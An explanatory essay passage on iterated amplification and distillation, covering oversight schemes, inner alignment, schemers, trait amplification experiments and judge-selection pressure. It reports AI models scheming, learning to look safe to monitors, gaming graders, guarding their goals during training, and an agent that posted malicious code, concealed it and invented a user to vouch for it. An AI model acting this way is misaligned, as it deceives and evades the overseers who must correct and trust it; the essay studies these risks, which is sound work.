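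To divide up a request helpfully, a person has to work out what the user meant, guess what the user would object to, and balance the instructions against the user's wider interests. People do this largely without knowing how. An overseer who works on small pieces would tend to take requests too literally and might not notice that a sentence has two meanings. Wei Dai's example of where this could lead is an assistant that breaks into a bank.

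Christiano's answer was to start with a small core of reasoning that is corrigible but not very competent. As amplification made the system more capable, it would learn about language and its users from outside sources, including people, and use that knowledge to split tasks better. It might make serious mistakes in the meantime, but it would not be trying to take control.

Wei Dai replied that learning from outsiders brings back the same dilemma. If the system asks an outside expert large questions, it may manipulate the expert and learn from the distorted answers. If it asks only small questions, it misses knowledge that people use but cannot explain. Wei Dai also doubted that an assistant with so little understanding could be both useful and safe. Christiano called the objection reasonable but not decisive, and gave it half the prize money.

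The wording of a subquestion can matter a great deal. Christiano had once suggested asking "What does the user want?" and then asking which behaviour is best according to the answer. The first answer is only an estimate of the user's values. If the second question presents that estimate as final, the best plan may be to stop the user from interfering, since a user who saw the plan might change it. Christiano later recommended asking what one should do, given that this is one's best guess about the user's values. A sensible answer can then include checking with the user.

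Most language-model procedures in use today avoid Wei Dai's problem because every step can read the whole request, and the models already know a great deal about language and people. For the same reason, they lack the protection against manipulation that small pieces were supposed to provide.

### What a student can learn besides its targets

The student may not be trustworthy even if the amplified team that trains it is. Hubinger separates two questions about any training method. The first, outer alignment, is whether a model that really pursued the training objective would be acceptable. The second, inner alignment, is whether training produces a model that pursues this objective rather than another that happened to give the same results.

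For a student that imitates its teacher, the answer to the first question depends on HCH, the tree of people consulting copies of themselves, because perfect imitation would approach it. Reaching HCH would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time. A real student learns from a finite set of questions, and many different policies can answer all of them correctly.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* describes the possibility that the student draws on several different schemers, meaning agents that pursue hidden goals. These schemers would all behave alike on the training questions but might behave differently elsewhere. Redwood Research thinks this could be an improvement if the teacher was itself a schemer with one consistent plan, because distillation might break up the plan while keeping the teacher's useful abilities. But distillation could presumably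 break up a good teacher's intentions too.

Training targets can also be perfect even though the model produced them for the wrong reasons. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a coding model that could cheat by writing the expected test results into its program. The model reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it writes an honest program instead. Meinke calls this reward-seeking without reward hacking, since the model does what its developers intended but only because it expects a higher reward. If only the finished program becomes a training target, the target doesn't distinguish this model from one that never considered cheating.

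Yudkowsky raised a related difficulty about detecting hidden behavior. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send signals to a mobile phone. A perfect imitation of a person would avoid the problem, because its work would have only the properties that the person's work has. But imitating a person exactly may be harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program whose moves a scholar cannot distinguish from those of the Japanese master Shusaku than to build one that would beat him. An AI able to imitate people that closely would already be very powerful, and developers would need a way to trust it before the loop began.

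Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is not plausible, but said the scheme does not depend on it. The imitations could make many mistakes, as long as none of them amounted to pursuing another goal. A commenter on the prize post doubted that even the first distillation step could guarantee this, since the most important decisions will arise in extreme situations that are hard to test. Christiano replied that the student only has to stay corrigible in those situations, not act wisely. He thought corrigibility was probably easy enough to learn, though he was far from certain, and he was less confident that training could prevent catastrophic failures on unfamiliar inputs.

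How much can go wrong also depends on whether the student is trained to imitate the team or to maximise a score the team gives it. Suppose the team is one person and two copies of the current model, and the first model is useless. If every student imitates its team perfectly, Aₙ behaves like a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 people after ten rounds. A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* used this calculation to argue that the imitation version is safe, but thought the score-maximising version is not.

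Hubinger's analysis supports the distinction. When the student maximises approval, the process approaches a tree in which people alternate with models, and does not generally approach HCH. Each model is trained to win the approval of a person who is consulting an earlier model. Such models might produce good ideas that no person would have had, and people may recognise a good idea more easily than they come up with one. But the training also directly rewards a model for fooling the person, which makes it difficult to guarantee anything about the tree.

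### Oversight by the amplified agent

Christiano's main safeguard is to have the team inspect the student as well as teach it. One copy may be unable to understand another's reasoning, but a person with many copies should be better able to. Hubinger describes two ways to organise the inspection.

With intermittent oversight, the team examines the model each time the developers update the policy the model is learning to imitate. The team looks for inputs that make the model misbehave and uses transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a network is computing. The overseer is then always at least as strong as the team the model was trained to imitate. However, the model could become stronger than that team if it finds a more efficient way to do the team's work. Deception may also be easier to hide than to find, so even a stronger overseer could miss it.

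Another weakness is that the model trains between inspections. If it becomes deceptive during that time, it may already be concealing its reasoning by the next inspection.

Relaxed adversarial training makes oversight part of every training step. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model fails and trains on those. In the relaxed form, the team estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and training reduces the estimate along with the imitation error:

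L(θ) = imitation error + λ × (the team's estimate of the probability of catastrophe)

Here λ sets how much the estimate of danger counts. Training against this estimate could steer a model away from deception before it starts. But because training acts on the estimate rather than the danger, the model may learn to look safe to the overseer, just as a model penalised by a judge for incriminating reasoning can learn to hide it. The method also takes far more of the team's time than occasional inspections.

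Hubinger suggests checking for myopia, a simpler property that would rule out deception. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what HCH would say, and not by the answer's later effects. A model that chose answers for their later effects might give a person simpler and less useful answers to make the person's behaviour easier to predict. Myopia might be easier to verify than honesty, but verifying it still requires understanding how the model chooses its answers.

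The inductive argument depends heavily on these safeguards. In 2018 Christiano told Yudkowsky that if either overseeing a model in this way or making it reliable in the worst case were proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

### Training a model on its own outputs

Some of these questions are open to experiment. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models a trait and then trained a series of successors, each on text written by the model before it. The seven traits included misalignment, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism ("lucky") and a mystical, gushing tone ("bliss"). GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed its trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted the trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above that of the first model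 with the trait, in the fourth cycle or later. (This is amplification of a trait, not of a policy's ability.)

The experiments used three kinds of training. In two, each successor started from the original model and learned to imitate its predecessor's chat replies or documents. In the third, the model learned to prefer its own recent replies to those of the original model.

| Training | Each cycle starts from | Usual result | Cases in which the trait grew |
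|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat replies | Original model | Persisted or faded | A few settings, with a large loss of coherence |
| Imitating documents | Original model | Persisted or faded | 12 of 270 runs, with a large loss of coherence |
| Preferring its own replies | Previous model | Grew in many settings | Mostly coherent, but with much shorter sentences |
| Preferring its own replies | Original model | Persisted or faded | One combination of settings, with no growth after the second cycle |

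Under imitation, small changes in the setup could stop a trait from growing. The "lucky" trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated one of the successful "lucky" runs with new random choices, the trait did not grow in any of ten attempts. In the same test, sycophancy grew in five of ten. The most extreme "lucky" model wrote almost nothing but strings of emoji, which would be hard for a developer to overlook.

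Preference training behaved differently, and its formula suggests why. The method, direct preference optimisation, takes a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ to the same prompt x and minimises

L(θ) = −log σ( β [ log (π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The reference model π_ref acts as an anchor, and β controls how strongly training discourages the new model from moving away from it. In the continual version, the anchor in each cycle was the model from the cycle before. The penalty therefore limited each step but not the total distance. Starting every cycle from the original model removed nearly all of the growth.

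In the drift formula, r was usually at or below 1 for imitation and above 1 for continual preference training. The imitation result is reassuring about unwanted traits that enter the loop by accident, but less so about wanted ones. The losses in copying that reduce misalignment could also reduce honesty or deference to users, which were not among the seven traits.

The experiment tests only part of Christiano's loop. The models wrote their training data in one attempt, with no team, no person and no step that improved the answers. The models were small by current standards, the datasets were also small, and each trait's score came from only 12 questions. But the results suggest an easy precaution, which is to distil each round into a fresh copy of the original model instead of continuing to train the previous round's model.

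### When a judge chooses the answers

Developers often use a judge to select answers before training on them, which adds a pressure to satisfy the judge that plain imitation lacks. Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that this pressure can do harm even when nobody trains the model. They had a language model edit an essay repeatedly, using feedback and scores from a second copy of the same model. The scores rose, but by human judgement the essays failed to improve or got worse. The severity depended on the model's size and on how much context the writer and the judge shared.

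Wu and Raghunathan have since found the same pattern on problems with known answers when they used an untrained verifier. Their remedy was to train the verifier against reference solutions, which do not exist for essays and policy advice. Amplification is particularly prone to this problem because its writers and judges are often copies of one model and share the same blind spots.

A model might also influence its training on purpose. In October 2026 Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally considers, unprompted, how its behaviour in training will affect later versions of itself. The model appeared to be defending goals that it thought its developers wanted it to have, but Apollo is concerned that a model with bad goals could defend them in the same way. The third premise of the inductive argument assumes that the teacher determines what the student learns.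 A student that chooses its training behaviour to keep its present goals would weaken that assumption, and it would have a new opportunity to do so in each round of the loop.

By November 2026, Christiano had become pessimistic. Speaking in Toronto alongside Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), both speakers worried that training gives AI an incentive to get a high score rather than to genuinely help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on the software site GitHub during a safety evaluation. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done and invented a user to vouch for the code.

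*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues more generally that if breaking a safety rule increases a model's reward even after expected penalties, training can teach the model to treat the rule as an obstacle. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

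This concern applies to distillation even when the student only imitates. Suppose 2% of a model's drafts contain a persuasive falsehood, and the judge prefers any such draft to every honest one. If the student imitated randomly chosen drafts, 2% of its training targets would contain the falsehood. If it instead imitated the judge's pick from each set of 64 drafts, about 73% of its targets would contain it, because the chance that at least one of 64 drafts does is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴. A student that reproduced these targets would write the falsehood about 73% of the time, and after another round of selection nearly every target would contain it. Starting each round from a fresh copy of the original model would not prevent this, because the falsehood is in the training data.
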